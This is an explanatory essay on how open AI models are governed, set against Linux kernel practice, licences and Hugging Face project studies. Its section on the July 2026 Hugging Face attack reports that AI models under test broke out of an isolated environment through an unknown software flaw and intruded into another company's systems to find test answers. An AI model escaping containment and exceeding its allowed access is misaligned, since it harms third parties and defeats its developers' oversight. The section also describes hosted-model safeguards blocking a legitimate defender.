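# Who governs open AI models: stewardship, licences, release decisions and responsibility for safety

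## What is an open AI model, and how does open-source software govern its releases?

An open AI model is one that anyone can download and run on their own machines, instead of reaching it only through its developer's website or paid service. Companies, universities and volunteer groups publish such models, mostly on sites called model hubs, such as Hugging Face. The practice takes its name and many of its ideals from open-source software, whose licences let anyone read the code, change it and pass it on. Over several decades, open-source developers have worked out how to decide what goes into a release, who looks after a project and who fixes its faults. Whether their methods suit AI models is a newer question, and answering it requires knowing what a model consists of and how a large software project runs.

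### Weights, and two meanings of "open"

A model consists of an architecture, which specifies its calculations, and weights, which are the numbers used in them, often many billions. Developers set the weights by running a training program over a large body of data, which adjusts the numbers little by little to improve the model's outputs. Anyone who has the weights and the fairly short program that runs them can use or alter the model without asking its developer. People usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on clinical notes, and someone else might fine-tune the same model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Each result is a derivative model, which its maker can also publish.

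An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the developer withholds everything else. "Open source AI" is a stricter term. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. It requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. They must also receive the "preferred form" for making modifications. In software, that means the source code as a programmer would edit it, not a scrambled or partly processed version. A trained model has no single equivalent, so the Initiative requires three things: the weights and other parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and what it calls "data information". A company that publishes only weights, even under a permissive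 licence, has released an open-weight model but not open source AI, because the Initiative applies the same requirements to "open source weights" as to a whole system.

The unusual requirement concerns data information. A developer must describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The description must cover all the data, including any that the developer cannot share, and explain where it came from and how the developer chose, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list the data that is publicly available or obtainable from third parties, including for a fee, and say where to get it. The definition does not require the developer to release the data itself. In an explanatory page, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Initiative says this is because developers cannot lawfully or ethically distribute all raw data.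 Medical records are the obvious example. But the same page includes "all legally shareable data" among the components of an open system, which is a stronger demand than a list of sources, so a developer could fairly ask which one is binding. In either case, an outsider may be able to check how an open source model was built without being able to rebuild it.

The OSPO Alliance's slides, *The Open Source AI Definition* (2025), list Pythia, OLMo and Amber among the early examples of open source AI and exclude Llama, Mixtral and Granite, all from companies. The definition doesn't specify which legal instrument developers should use to make the weights open because, as InfoQ (2024) reported, the copyright status of data and parameters is still unsettled. Developers have used licences ranging from OpenMDW, a permissive licence written for models, to behavioural-use licences, which forbid listed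 uses and so fail the "any purpose" test.

### How a change gets into the Linux kernel

Software projects govern themselves in many ways. The Linux kernel is a good example to study because it is large and its developers have written down how they work. The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system and shares out a computer's processor, memory and devices among all the other programs. It runs on phones, televisions, web servers and supercomputers. About 2,000 people contribute to it each year, according to the kernel documentation's *How the development process works*, and they release a new major version every two or three months.

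A contributor writes a patch, a proposed change to the code, and posts it to the mailing list for the relevant part of the kernel. Other developers on the list reply with objections. They have no formal veto, but the contributor has to make the changes they ask for or justify not making them. The patch then needs approval from a maintainer, a person with authority to accept or refuse changes. Each subsystem of the kernel, such as networking or memory management, usually has one. Subsystem maintainers can reject a patch, or they may not get round to it because most have day jobs. The documentation advises contributors to be persistent.

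A maintainer who accepts the patch adds it to their own copy of the kernel. Stephen Rothwell combines the maintainers' copies into linux-next, a preview of the next version, which exposes conflicts between developers' changes. Some maintainers pass their collected patches to a more senior maintainer, who can also refuse them, though the chain rarely has more than two or three links.

Linus Torvalds, who began the Linux kernel in 1991, makes the final decision about what enters the mainline, the official version. During the "merge window", about two weeks in each cycle, senior maintainers ask him to pull in their collections of patches. He can refuse any of them, but mostly he does not look closely, because he trusts the maintainers, who trust the people below them. The developers call this a "chain of trust". Of more than 9,500 patches that went into version 2.6.38, Torvalds picked only 112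 himself.

In the six to ten weeks after patches are merged, Torvalds publishes a trial version about once a week and accepts little except fixes. A merged patch that breaks something that used to work is quite likely to be removed. When he decides the kernel is stable enough, he releases it, normally with a handful of known faults, on the view that further delay would only add to the changes waiting for the next round. No outside body approves the release. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who leads the "stable team", then publishes smaller updates, accepting a patch only if it fixes a significant bug and is already in the mainline.

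### From a private report to a public notice

Security faults follow a different process, because discussing an unrepaired fault in public helps attackers first. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* requires the person who finds one to email the maintainers of the affected subsystem privately, normally with a copy to the kernel's security team, and to include the affected version and a way to reproduce the problem. The team is a handful of experienced kernel developers. According to LWN.net's item on Kroah-Hartman's account of the team, they serve as individuals and may not tell even their employers about a fault until it is resolved.

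Once the maintainers have a sound fix, they prefer to publish it immediately. The reporter or an affected company can ask them to hold it for up to seven days, or fourteen in exceptional cases, but only to allow time for testing and large rollouts. The maintainers then add the patch to the public code without labelling it as a security fix.

The public notice comes later and from different people. A CVE number (for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an entry in an international catalogue of security faults, and three developers assign them for the kernel. Each of the three reviews every change in each stable release, and a fix normally gets a number if two of them vote for it (Kroah-Hartman, 2026, *Linux CVE assignment process*). They usually wait one or two weeks after the release, so that people who update regularly have the repair before the fault is made public. They are very cautious,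 because almost any kernel bug might turn out to be exploitable, and they issue about 60 numbers a week. In July 2026 the project published 432 in under two days, which Wheeler (2026), in *432 Linux kernel CVEs*, called expected. Only the maintainers of the affected subsystem have the authority to dispute a number, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs*.

A fault called Copy Fail, which let an ordinary user of a machine take full control of it, strained this system in 2026. According to *CVE-2026-31431*, by the security firm Centripetal, a researcher reported the fault on 23 March, developers had proposed and reviewed patches by 25 March, and the fix reached the mainline on 1 April. The fault received its CVE number on 22 April. The researcher then published working attack code before many Linux distributions, the packaged operating systems that most people install, had included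 the fix. One critic on a security mailing list called the disclosure process opaque and "seemingly hostile". Kroah-Hartman replied, "Hostile to whom? Distros that do not follow the stable kernel releases?" In another message, *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* (2026), he wrote that the report had not stood out among hundreds or thousands of others until the attack code came out.

Both sides are partly right. The kernel's developers wrote a fix within days, as they undertake to do, but they cannot install it on anyone's machine. Their policy of not flagging security fixes also makes it hard for distributors who pick patches selectively to tell which ones matter for security.

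The private stage is shrinking. In May 2026 the developers adopted new rules, set out in Willy Tarreau's patch series *Documentation* (2026). Under the current text, anyone who finds a bug with the help of AI should treat it as already public. The security team had noticed that several researchers kept finding the same bugs with such tools, often on the same day. Reporters should still withhold the code that triggers the bug until a maintainer asks for it.

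### Four powers, and what the Linux Foundation holds

The Linux kernel illustrates four powers that outsiders often treat as one when they ask who "controls" an open project: accepting changes, publishing a release, controlling the name, and forking (starting an independent version from a copy of the code).

Linux maintainers decide which changes to accept, with Torvalds at the top. The power to publish is closely related but can be held separately. Torvalds releases the mainline, Kroah-Hartman releases the stable updates, and each distributor decides what to ship to its own users.

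Torvalds personally owns the Linux trademark, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit with many technology companies among its members, is his exclusive licensee. Anyone who wants to sell a software product with "Linux" in its brand must apply to the Foundation for a sublicence, which is free and perpetual. In return, as the Foundation explains in *The Linux Mark*, the holder agrees not to challenge Torvalds's ownership.

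Anyone can fork an open-source project, because an open-source licence must let people modify the code and distribute the result. A contributor whose patch every maintainer has refused can still publish a kernel that includes it. But the fork does not come with the original project's name or the labour of its maintainers, so forking is a serious threat only to a project whose maintainers have lost their contributors' confidence.

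Of the four powers, the Linux Foundation has only two: it administers the name on behalf of its owner and, like anyone else, can fork the kernel. It neither accepts changes nor publishes kernels. It supports the project by employing Torvalds and Kroah-Hartman, which keeps them independent of any one technology company, and by paying for the project's servers. The kernel developers also have an elected Technical Advisory Board whose chair sits on the Foundation's own board, but the Linux Foundation Technical Advisory Board's *TAB AMA* (2024) describes the advisory board's influence as simply "the pooled influence of its members".

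Succession is a fair test of where authority lies, and until recently Linux kernel developers had no written plan for it. Dan Williams (2026), in *Documentation*, proposed one in January 2026. If the people who run the mainline can no longer do so and cannot arrange a handover, the organiser of the latest Maintainers Summit, an invitation-only meeting of senior developers, must open a discussion among its invitees within 72 hours. If the organiser can't, the chair of the advisory board does so. The group then has two weeks to tell the wider community what happens next. The maintainers therefore make the choice, and the Linux kernel documentation's *Linux kernel project continuity* requires the Foundation to support and carry out the plan, with guidance from the advisory board.

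### Other ways to run a project

Some projects, such as Linux, have a single leader, usually the founder, who by custom has the final say. The programming language Python worked this way until Guido van Rossum stepped down in 2018. In a maintainer council, the existing maintainers decide together and choose who joins them. *Open Source Governance Practices* (Foster, 2026) recommends this as a simple starting point. Larger projects often move to a steering committee, elected by contributors, that settles project-wide questions. In a company-led project, one firm owns the name and sets the direction, and some of these firms never let outsiders into important positions. A foundation-hosted project has given its trademark, code repositories and websites to a non-profit, so that competing companies can work on it as equals.

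These forms can overlap, because some describe who decides and others who owns. For example, a foundation can host a project that a maintainer council runs day to day. Linux is unusual because its founder kept the trademark, which a foundation would typically take over. Foster warns that such a transfer is in effect permanent and does not by itself bring new contributors. With company ownership, the risk is instead that the owner changes the licence terms. HashiCorp and Redis moved their software off open-source licences, and users responded by creating the forks OpenTofu and Valkey.

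### Why the licence does not choose its users

All of these forms depend on licences that meet the Open Source Definition, a list of ten conditions that grew out of the guidelines of Debian, a volunteer-run Linux distribution. Two conditions matter greatly to arguments about misuse. Under point 5, a licence may not discriminate against any person or group, and under point 6, it may not restrict use in any field, such as business or genetic research.

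The reasons are mostly practical. In *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), the Open Source Initiative justifies point 5 by saying that a project gains most when the widest range of people can contribute, and point 6 by saying that it wants commercial users to join the community and not feel shut out. A licence may remind users that export laws apply to them, but it may not write those laws into its own terms. Experience also showed that restrictions can outlast their purpose. The University of California, Berkeley, once released an electronics design program under a licence that barred the South African police from using it. The ban stayed in the licence after apartheid ended, and everyone who built on the program had to pass it on.

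None of this reasoning deals with a user who intends serious harm. The Initiative's notes weigh exclusion against participation and leave wrongdoing to the law, a position that was easy to hold when the software was a compiler or text editor. That position also shapes how maintainers see their duties. Kroah-Hartman declines to rate the severity of any kernel fault because "open source can not dictate use". He argues that developers do not know whether their code is running a watch or a data centre, so only whoever deployed it can judge the danger.

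Open-source licences disclaim warranties and liability partly because developers don't know who their users are and can't turn away risky ones, so they can't limit the risk. They also charge users nothing, so they have no income from them to cover it. In a 2003 thread on the Open Source Initiative's mailing list, *Why? & Re: Will we be sued?*, a contributor asked why developers should willingly accept liability for software they give away. The thread was about infringement lawsuits, and the contributor thought only a few wealthy defendants were worth suing. Another subscriber, writing from outside the United States, was less sure, and suggested that an individual developer with a house and a car might be worth suing too.

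## Which parts of software governance carry over to model weights?

The Linux kernel's way of working depends on a few properties of source code. Programmers can read it, they can make a change small enough for one person to check, and anyone with an ordinary computer can turn the code into a working program. Forking carries over to model weights, which are also files that people can copy, host and alter, but review and repair mostly do not. The kernel's security depends on review and repair. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), writing in the *Wisconsin Law Review*, want to go beyond the software analogy and decide separately how open each component of an AI system should be. This comparison supports their approach, because a model project also contains ordinary code, for which the old methods still work.

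### Reading the artefact and reviewing changes

A kernel maintainer who receives a patch can see which lines it changes, who wrote them and usually what they will do. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) argues that strangers can work together on software because its lines have authors and other developers can dispute them. The numbers in a weights file have no individual meaning. Nobody can point to the one that makes a model refuse a request, and fine-tuning can change millions of them at once. If a contributor offered a developer a fine-tuned version of its model, comparing the two files would show little more than that they differ. To judge the change, the developer would have to run both models on a large set of prompts, and might still miss a harmful change that appears only on prompts nobody thought to try.

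Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, contrast the "complete blueprint" that open source used to mean with weights, which are only the finished product. They argue that without the training data and the details of later training, outside researchers can only observe what the model does and cannot verify a developer's safety claims. This slightly understates what weights make possible. Although weights cannot be read like source code, someone who has them can study the calculations inside the model and run as many tests as they like, in private, on a version that will not change. Testing a company's hosted model is much harder. Researchers often cannot tell which version they have been given, and the company may monitor them or cut them off, as Tan and colleagues point out.

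Small, reviewable changes do work in the rest of a model project. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language model projects and found people collaborating on data, software, tests and computing power as well as on the models. Marin, one of the projects they describe, has run its research in public from the first day. It uses pull requests (proposed changes that others review before anyone adds them) and community code review, so reviewers can check a model's training recipe before anyone pays to run it.

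More than 1,000 people contributed to BLOOM, a multilingual model finished in 2022. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (Osborne, Ding and Kirk, 2024) reports that only 18 people had changed files in its Hugging Face repository. No other model on the site had more. Most of BLOOM's contributors must have worked elsewhere, on things like its training data, where one person's contribution can be separated from another's.

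### Who can rebuild a model

Software developers can usually contribute to a project with ordinary hardware and free tools. Rebuilding a large language model means repeating its pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, in which the model learns general patterns of language from a vast amount of text. According to Tan and colleagues, this takes thousands of specialised processors running for weeks or months, and even downloading and storing the data can be too much for a volunteer. In post-training, developers then use example answers and people's preferences between answers to make the model useful and teach it to refuse some requests. Companies often keep these materials private, so even a rival with enough processors could not repeat the work exactly.

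Fine-tuning costs far less than training from scratch because it starts from the finished weights, and with a small model one person can do it on a single graphics card. So almost anyone can alter an open-weight model, but only someone with the data and the computing power can rebuild it. In software, people who can alter a program can normally rebuild it too. A programmer who thinks the kernel's developers made a bad decision ten years ago can, with effort, reverse it. Someone who objects to a model's pre-training data can train the model further but cannot remove the data and start again. As the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* puts it, "upstream development decisions become the defaults downstream". Many of those decisions affect safety, including the choice of training data, which developers make long before outsiders see any weights.

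Choksi and colleagues separate "use openness", the freedom to use a model for anything, from "process openness", which means having everything needed to reproduce it bit for bit, including the random seeds. Process openness is a stricter standard than the Open Source AI Definition, which requires only enough to build a "substantially equivalent" system. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, has a permissive licence but no published training data or code. BLOOM has an open process but a licence that restricts uses. Of the models with the most sustained participation on Hugging Face, Choksi and colleagues judged only Geneformer, which analyses gene activity, to be open in both senses.

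### Patching, withdrawing and forking

A good kernel fix changes a few lines and leaves everything else alone. A developer can train a model to stop giving dangerous advice, but that training may disturb other behaviours, so the developer should test the whole model again before publishing it. The fix is also harder to apply to modified copies. Someone who maintains a fork of a program can often apply the original project's patch, but someone who has fine-tuned a faulty model would normally have to obtain the corrected weights and repeat the fine-tuning.

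Kernel developers cannot force anyone to update either, as the Copy Fail episode showed. But a company running an unpatched kernel usually puts itself at risk, so it has good reason to install the fix. If a model's fault is that it helps people commit crimes, the most dangerous users will prefer the faulty version.

A developer can also take down a bad version, but copies held elsewhere remain. People can get around access controls too. When Meta refused some people's requests for Llama 3, other users directed them to re-uploaded copies.

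Forking, by contrast, is easier with weights than with code. In software it is usually a last resort, but publishing an altered copy is an ordinary way to take part on Hugging Face, and Hugging Face (2026) attributes some of the site's growth to people making derivative models. The original developer has no routine way to combine these alterations into one improved model, as Torvalds does with kernel patches. Some people do blend several fine-tuned models into a new one, such as the anime image generator OrangeMix, whose maker warned users that many of the models in the blend drew on leaked weights. OrangeMix's users had to rely on its maker for this information, whereas a kernel developer can look up where a line of code came from.

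### What happens to models after publication

The kernel has a team that repairs old versions. To see whether models receive similar care, Castaño, Franch and colleagues (2023) collected the histories of more than 380,000 models in November 2023 for *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face*. They used a neural network to sort about 2.76 million commits (saved sets of changes) into three traditional categories: corrective (fixing faults), adaptive (adding features or variants) and perfective (making improvements). It labelled 89.3% as purely perfective and only 2.5% as purely corrective.

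Linåker and colleagues take this to mean that upkeep mostly improves performance and seldom fixes faults, unlike ordinary software maintenance, but the evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. The program read only the short message attached to each commit, and it counted "update README.md" as perfective although that changes only the documentation. If a developer replaced dangerous weights with safer ones and wrote "update pytorch_model.bin", that would probably have counted as perfective too, while fixing a typo could count as corrective. The study shows that developers rarely say they are fixing something, but how often they fix a model's behaviour is still unknown.

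Other figures from the same study suggest that continuing maintenance is rare. Half the models had three commits or fewer. The average gap between commits was 52.6 days but the median was 27 minutes, which suggests that many people upload a model, tidy its files in one sitting and then leave it alone. Some of the models with the most commits came from training programs that saved new weights automatically at each step. In *How do Machine Learning Models Change?*, Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues (2024) counted about 138,000 edits to the most common weights file and 225,000 to the README. Weights do change, but the earlier study found that edits to them become a smaller share of the work as a project ages.

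Users leave quickly too. Choksi and colleagues collected the public discussions and proposed changes for 1.12 million models between May 2022 and December 2024, and found that only 8.5% of the models had any. Activity around a model lasted 43 days on average, and even among models active for at least 100 days it fell steeply in the first 50. Activity declined fastest for the models with the most contributors, whereas popular software projects tend to last longer. Activity across the whole site grew over the same period, with almost nine times as many comments in the last three months as in the first three.

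People were moving to newer models. The researchers call these users "nomadic" and trace one group, who run models with Apple's MLX software, from each release to the next. A programmer who abandons a web framework may have to rewrite months of work, but trying a new model can be as simple as downloading it. The researchers suggest that a software community would need a hostile fork every 50 days to behave like this.

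These figures cover only the discussion pages on Hugging Face, but developers also talk on GitHub, Discord and Reddit. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) examines the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, where people help each other run and adapt open models of all kinds. Such a forum can outlive any particular model, but it has no authority to accept or refuse changes to a model's weights.

Downloads follow a different pattern from discussions. Osborne and colleagues examined 348,181 models in October 2023 and found that 1% of them accounted for 99% of downloads, while 71% had no downloads. Most of the repositories (87%) had a single contributor. Hugging Face has since passed two million models, and the pattern has barely changed. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), the company's own figures for January to August 2026 show that 1.5% of repositories received 99.2% of downloads.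 In Hugging Face's spring count, 200 models accounted for nearly half of all downloads.

Open-source software is also concentrated in a small share of projects, as Osborne and colleagues point out, so this weakness is not unique to model weights. The concentration may even help oversight, because a body that wanted to review the models behind most ordinary use could start with a few hundred. Such a review would be much less useful against deliberate misuse, because a criminal needs only one suitable model and can choose an obscure one.

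theCUBE Research found that only one of the 25 most downloaded repositories of 2026 was also among the 25 most liked. Downloads go largely to smaller, older models that companies have already built into their products. In software, a project needs a maintainer at this stage, after interest has faded and other people depend on it. The studies describe no equivalent of the kernel's stable team for models. On Whisper's page, the most active commenter was a Hugging Face employee, who wrote 29% of the comments, mostly answering technical questions about another company's model.

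### Is openness a security practice?

In July 2026, a few days after signing an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models, the Linux Foundation joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group led by the chipmaker Nvidia that develops open tools for securing AI. The Foundation gives its reasons in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), which argues that open-source software became trustworthy because anyone could inspect it and repair its flaws, and that open models likewise let many people examine a system's behaviour, find weaknesses and develop safeguards. It argues that a few closed models would be single points of failure, and that outsiders might not notice when they went wrong. It also argues that defenders need models as capable as those their attackers use.

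The inspection argument is strongest for the code around a model. An AI agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, needs a program called a harness to supply the model with information and carry out the actions it chooses. Developers can read, test and patch a harness like any other program, and the Foundation rightly complains that safety debates pay it too little attention. Inspecting weights mostly means testing them. Openness helps with this, because many testers will find more faults than a few, but in the kernel, finding a fault only starts a process that ends with a repair on people's machines. The Foundation concedes that released weights are "beyond any single developer's control" and that altered versions can be hard to trace. It calls for a stronger open ecosystem in response, but does not explain how a repair would reach the copies already in use.

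Critics of open release focus on those copies. People can remove the safeguards in an open model, and the developer cannot undo that or recall the weights. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that safety advocates also worry about timing, because observers commonly put open models three to six months behind the best closed ones, so a dangerous ability seen in a closed model may soon be available to download.

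The Foundation's other argument, about equal capability, does not depend on weights being easy to read or patch. A security team can make good use of a model it does not understand, and one did so that same month.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker entered through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal computer clusters over a weekend. The attacker reached a limited set of internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models. The company's AI-assisted monitoring had alerted it to the attack.

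The security team then had to reconstruct the attacker's actions from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first submitted real attack commands and malicious code to leading models from commercial providers. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from someone planning one. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. They finished in hours what they said would usually take days, and this analysis did not send the attacker's data or the stolen credentials outside the company.

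Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had carried out the attack. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a set of hacking problems, and had reduced their usual refusals to measure their full ability. The models broke out of an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers.

Hugging Face reports that the closed models failed at one task, analysing the log. It does not claim that it needed GLM-5.2 to close the hole or remove the attacker. It advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, and adds that this "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Supporters of open models have drawn broader conclusions from the attack. The Linux Foundation wrote that the defenders could analyse it and fix the problem "only because of their access to open models".

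Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told *Fortune*, "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Forlini notes that Delangue's business is built on open AI and that he has opposed restrictions on it before. He is right about the practical advantage, but an attacker who downloads the same model doesn't need permission either.

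This case shows that safeguards on hosted models can obstruct a legitimate defender during an emergency, and that the defender can turn to an open model instead. A single case can't show how often that happens, or whether open models help defenders more than attackers. Open weights may not have been the only remedy, either. OpenAI runs a "trusted access" programme that gives approved security teams fuller use of its models, and it admitted Hugging Face after the incident. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, it might have avoided the refusals, though it would still have had to send sensitive data to a supplier. The attackers were closed models being tested by their own developer, so the incident also counts against the idea that keeping weights private is enough to make a model safe.

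It also involved both a software flaw and a dangerous model. The models had got out of the test environment by using a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a widely used program for storing software packages. OpenAI reported the flaw privately to the vendor so it could issue a patch, much as the kernel's developers would want. OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model and barred its own researchers from using it, which it could do because nobody else had the weights.

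## Who decides today whether an open model is released?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer withhold them as OpenAI did, so it matters a lot who can decide to publish. Torvalds makes that decision for the Linux kernel. For AI models, who decides varies by project and usually depends on who arranged the training and who holds the finished files.

The fullest account of how such projects make decisions is the interview study by Linåker and colleagues. To choose projects, the researchers searched Hugging Face for language models that other people had adapted more than 100 times and, among the 250 most downloaded, looked for those with the most discussion. This list contained no community-driven projects, so they added others they knew of, and 11 of the 17 interviewees came from these additions. Most interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes and covered how people work together,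 why they take part and how each project governs itself. A second researcher reviewed the coding of each transcript, and the team sent its findings to the interviewees to check. One of the four researchers works for Hugging Face, which ran one of the projects and coordinated another, though they describe plainly how much power the company had.

The researchers describe five types of project. A project may be run by a company, a single research institute or several institutes together. The other two types are grassroots projects, which draw on large numbers of volunteers and are sponsored by either a non-profit or a company.

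### Companies and research institutes

In a company-led project, such as Meta's Llama or Hugging Face's SmolLM, the company's staff and contractors have the final say on how to design and build the model. In practice, the company also decides whether to release it, since no one else has the weights.

Outsiders can make requests, and a few are more closely involved. Hugging Face gave several startups an unfinished version of SmolLM and used their comments before publishing the final one. AI Singapore, a research programme that builds models for Southeast Asian languages, talked to Meta's Llama team in private Slack channels and had early access. SCB 10X, a Thai bank's innovation arm, brings in university researchers to help collect and label data for its Typhoon models. These arrangements let outsiders improve a model, but as the interviewees describe them, none included a vote on its release.

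A company can also keep some control over a model after releasing it. Meta's Llama licence requires the makers of derivative models to keep "Llama" in the name, and users above a certain size need a separate licence. A developer at the Chinese company Ant Group told the researchers of being unable even to apply for access from mainland China.

Research institutes such as Ai2, which makes OLMo, and AI Singapore, which makes SEA-LION, have similar authority over their own models. They are less independent, however, because they rely on donors and partners, who gain informal influence. The National University of Singapore hosts AI Singapore, and most outside contributors need a contract setting out their work. One interviewee there said that many partners give far more than their agreement requires.

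When several institutes work together, they agree in advance who has authority, in a grant or partnership agreement. Ten German organisations built the OpenGPT-X project's models, led by the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS. The grant agreement assigned tasks to each partner, such as evaluation to TU Dresden. An outsider who wants a say in such a project needs to become a partner before the work begins.

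Public money also creates an expectation of release. The Fraunhofer interviewee pointed out that taxpayers had funded the 800,000 hours of processor time used to train Teuken-7B, and thought the public should get something back. A developer at the National Library of Norway said, "we release whatever we are allowed to release here". Linåker and colleagues found that what developers are allowed to publish, including the models themselves, depends partly on copyright restrictions and interventions by rights-holders. A publisher whose books are in the training data may therefore have more power over a release than a volunteer who spent months on the project.

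### BigScience and the limits of a committee

The study's main example of a grassroots project with a company sponsor is the BigScience Workshop, which ran from May 2021 to July 2022 and trained BLOOM. It began after GENCI, the French national computing agency, granted it time on the public supercomputer Jean Zay, according to *BLOOM* (2022), the project's paper on the model. Hugging Face coordinated the work. The organisers sent 200 to 300 personal invitations, partly to reach people outside their own networks, and then opened the project to anyone. More than 1,000 volunteers from over 250 organisations joined.

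Participants in the BigScience project worked in groups, each with its own subject. One tried out ways for a model to look up information, another compared basic designs, and others dealt with the sources of the training data or the project's carbon footprint. Participants could start new groups, and *BigScience* (2022), the project's case study of itself, reports that the 10 groups the organisers first proposed grew to 30. Volunteers also drafted an ethical charter by consensus. *Stronger Together* (2023), a paper on how such charters fit with licences and technical documents, adds that working groups were responsible for scrutinising the project and overseeing access to the model and its use.

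This gave volunteers a good deal of influence over BLOOM's data, design and values, but Hugging Face's chief scientific officer had the authority to make final decisions. Between 12 and 45 Hugging Face employees worked on the project full time, and most of the company's staff on the project also sat in working groups. Only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, so a working group could recommend a training run but needed the company to arrange it.

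An interviewee from EleutherAI, another grassroots group, thought even this was too collective. The interviewee said that BigScience "was done by committee" and took a lot of work and time, because guiding dozens of people means finding a compromise they can all accept. The interviewee called committees "very inefficient ways to reach consensus".

The complaint is believable, but it is one person's impression, and EleutherAI has chosen to run its own main tools differently. It also overstates how much BigScience was run by committee, since one executive could break a deadlock. Some of the slowness probably came from work the organisers wanted to do, such as teaching newcomers and recruiting in regions they would otherwise have missed. Members later took the project's code and techniques to companies including Mistral and Cohere. Still, wide participation takes time, which a project with a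 fixed allocation on someone else's supercomputer may not have.

BigScience was also temporary, so a volunteer who objects to BLOOM today has no working group to approach. *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access* (2023) notes that BigScience members still collaborate, though less intensively.

Hugging Face used a similar structure for BigCode, its project with the software company ServiceNow on models that write code. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) assigns all technical governance to working groups and task forces. The project also gave programmers a tool for deciding whether their own code stayed in the training data. This power is narrow, but people outside the project hold it and can use it without persuading a committee.

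### Core teams with many helpers

Grassroots projects with a non-profit sponsor mostly avoid the committee problem by giving important decisions to a small core team. EleutherAI, which made the Pythia models, has two software libraries, one for training models and one for testing them. The same interviewee said the team values the community's input but "we are the decision makers". Dozens of users rely on the training library in production and thousands on the testing library, so a careless change could break many other people's work.

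EleutherAI controls new research much less tightly than its libraries, which are ordinary software. Anyone can start a project in its online chat channels, and when the staff like a proposal but have no time for it, they may ask the person who suggested it to lead the work. The interviews contain less information about who at EleutherAI decides whether to publish a model's weights.

At the SpeakLeash Foundation, which makes the Polish-language Bielik models, the founders make the critical decisions about training. One interviewee said that few people in Poland have the necessary expertise and that involving 300 people in the training would be "very unoptimized". The foundation's online community has about 100 active members and 3,500 passive ones. Members have built tools for collecting data and checking its quality, and have given more than 60,000 answers to surveys on whether pieces of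 text are toxic. People with no say in whether Bielik is released may therefore have affected what it treats as offensive.

Aya gave its contributors more freedom. Cohere for AI, the non-profit arm of the startup Cohere, recruited over 3,000 people to help build a model covering 101 languages. These contributors chose how much to do and whether to lead, while the staff, who called themselves "initiators", set the structure and deadlines. An interviewee from the organisation described such projects as built "by the community for the community".

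Linåker and colleagues list Aya under non-profit sponsorship in their findings but under company sponsorship in their discussion, where they name Cohere as the lead sponsor. The inconsistency is understandable, because the sponsor is a company's non-profit arm. The distinction would matter if the arm wanted to publish a model and the company did not, and nothing in the interviews indicates which of them would decide.

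### Two companies, one set of weights

Most of these projects had one obvious publisher for the finished model, but Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions, had at least two. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credited Patrick Esser of Runway, another startup, and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich with leading the work. They had built on their earlier research, with help from EleutherAI, the data group LAION and Stability AI's staff.

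In October 2022 Runway published the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to remove them, calling them a leak of its intellectual property. A Hugging Face employee, julien-c, announced the request in *Legal issue(s)*, a public thread on the model's page, and marked the model as having disputed rights. Hugging Face was still waiting for a formal legal demand and did not know of any agreement between the two companies. It reserved the right to disable the page later and asked both sides to explain themselves in public.

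Runway's chief executive did so, writing that version 1.5 continued research his company had helped to create and publish, that Stable Diffusion already had an open licence, and that there had been "no breach of IP". He also thanked Stability AI "for the compute donation", wording that presented the company as a donor rather than an owner. Stability AI's lawyers then withdrew the request, and Hugging Face closed the thread. Stability AI gave no public explanation there.

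The people commenting underneath, most of them anonymous, were arguing about two different rights, the right to distribute a modified model and the right to use its name. One said that 1.5 was covered by the licence on earlier versions, which let anyone alter the model and distribute the result. Others objected to the name and asked why Runway didn't call its own version Runway Diffusion. With Linux, the two rights are clearly separate. The companies behind Stable Diffusion may have had a private contract on these points, but neither cited one in the thread.

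Several commenters believed that Stability AI was holding 1.5 back until it could make sexual images and faked pictures of celebrities harder to produce. The thread does not confirm this, because the takedown request was about ownership. If they were right, Stability AI could delay the release only until a collaborator disagreed. When several organisations have a copy of the weights and no rule binds them, any one of them can publish the model, whatever the others prefer.

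Responsibility also became unclear. A later news report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, examined the use of image generators to make sexual images of children. Researchers had found such material in a dataset used to train several popular models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5. Runway, which had created that version, did not respond to the journalists. Stability AI's spokesperson stressed that the company had not released the model, although it had paid for the computing and had once demanded the removal of the weights as its own property.

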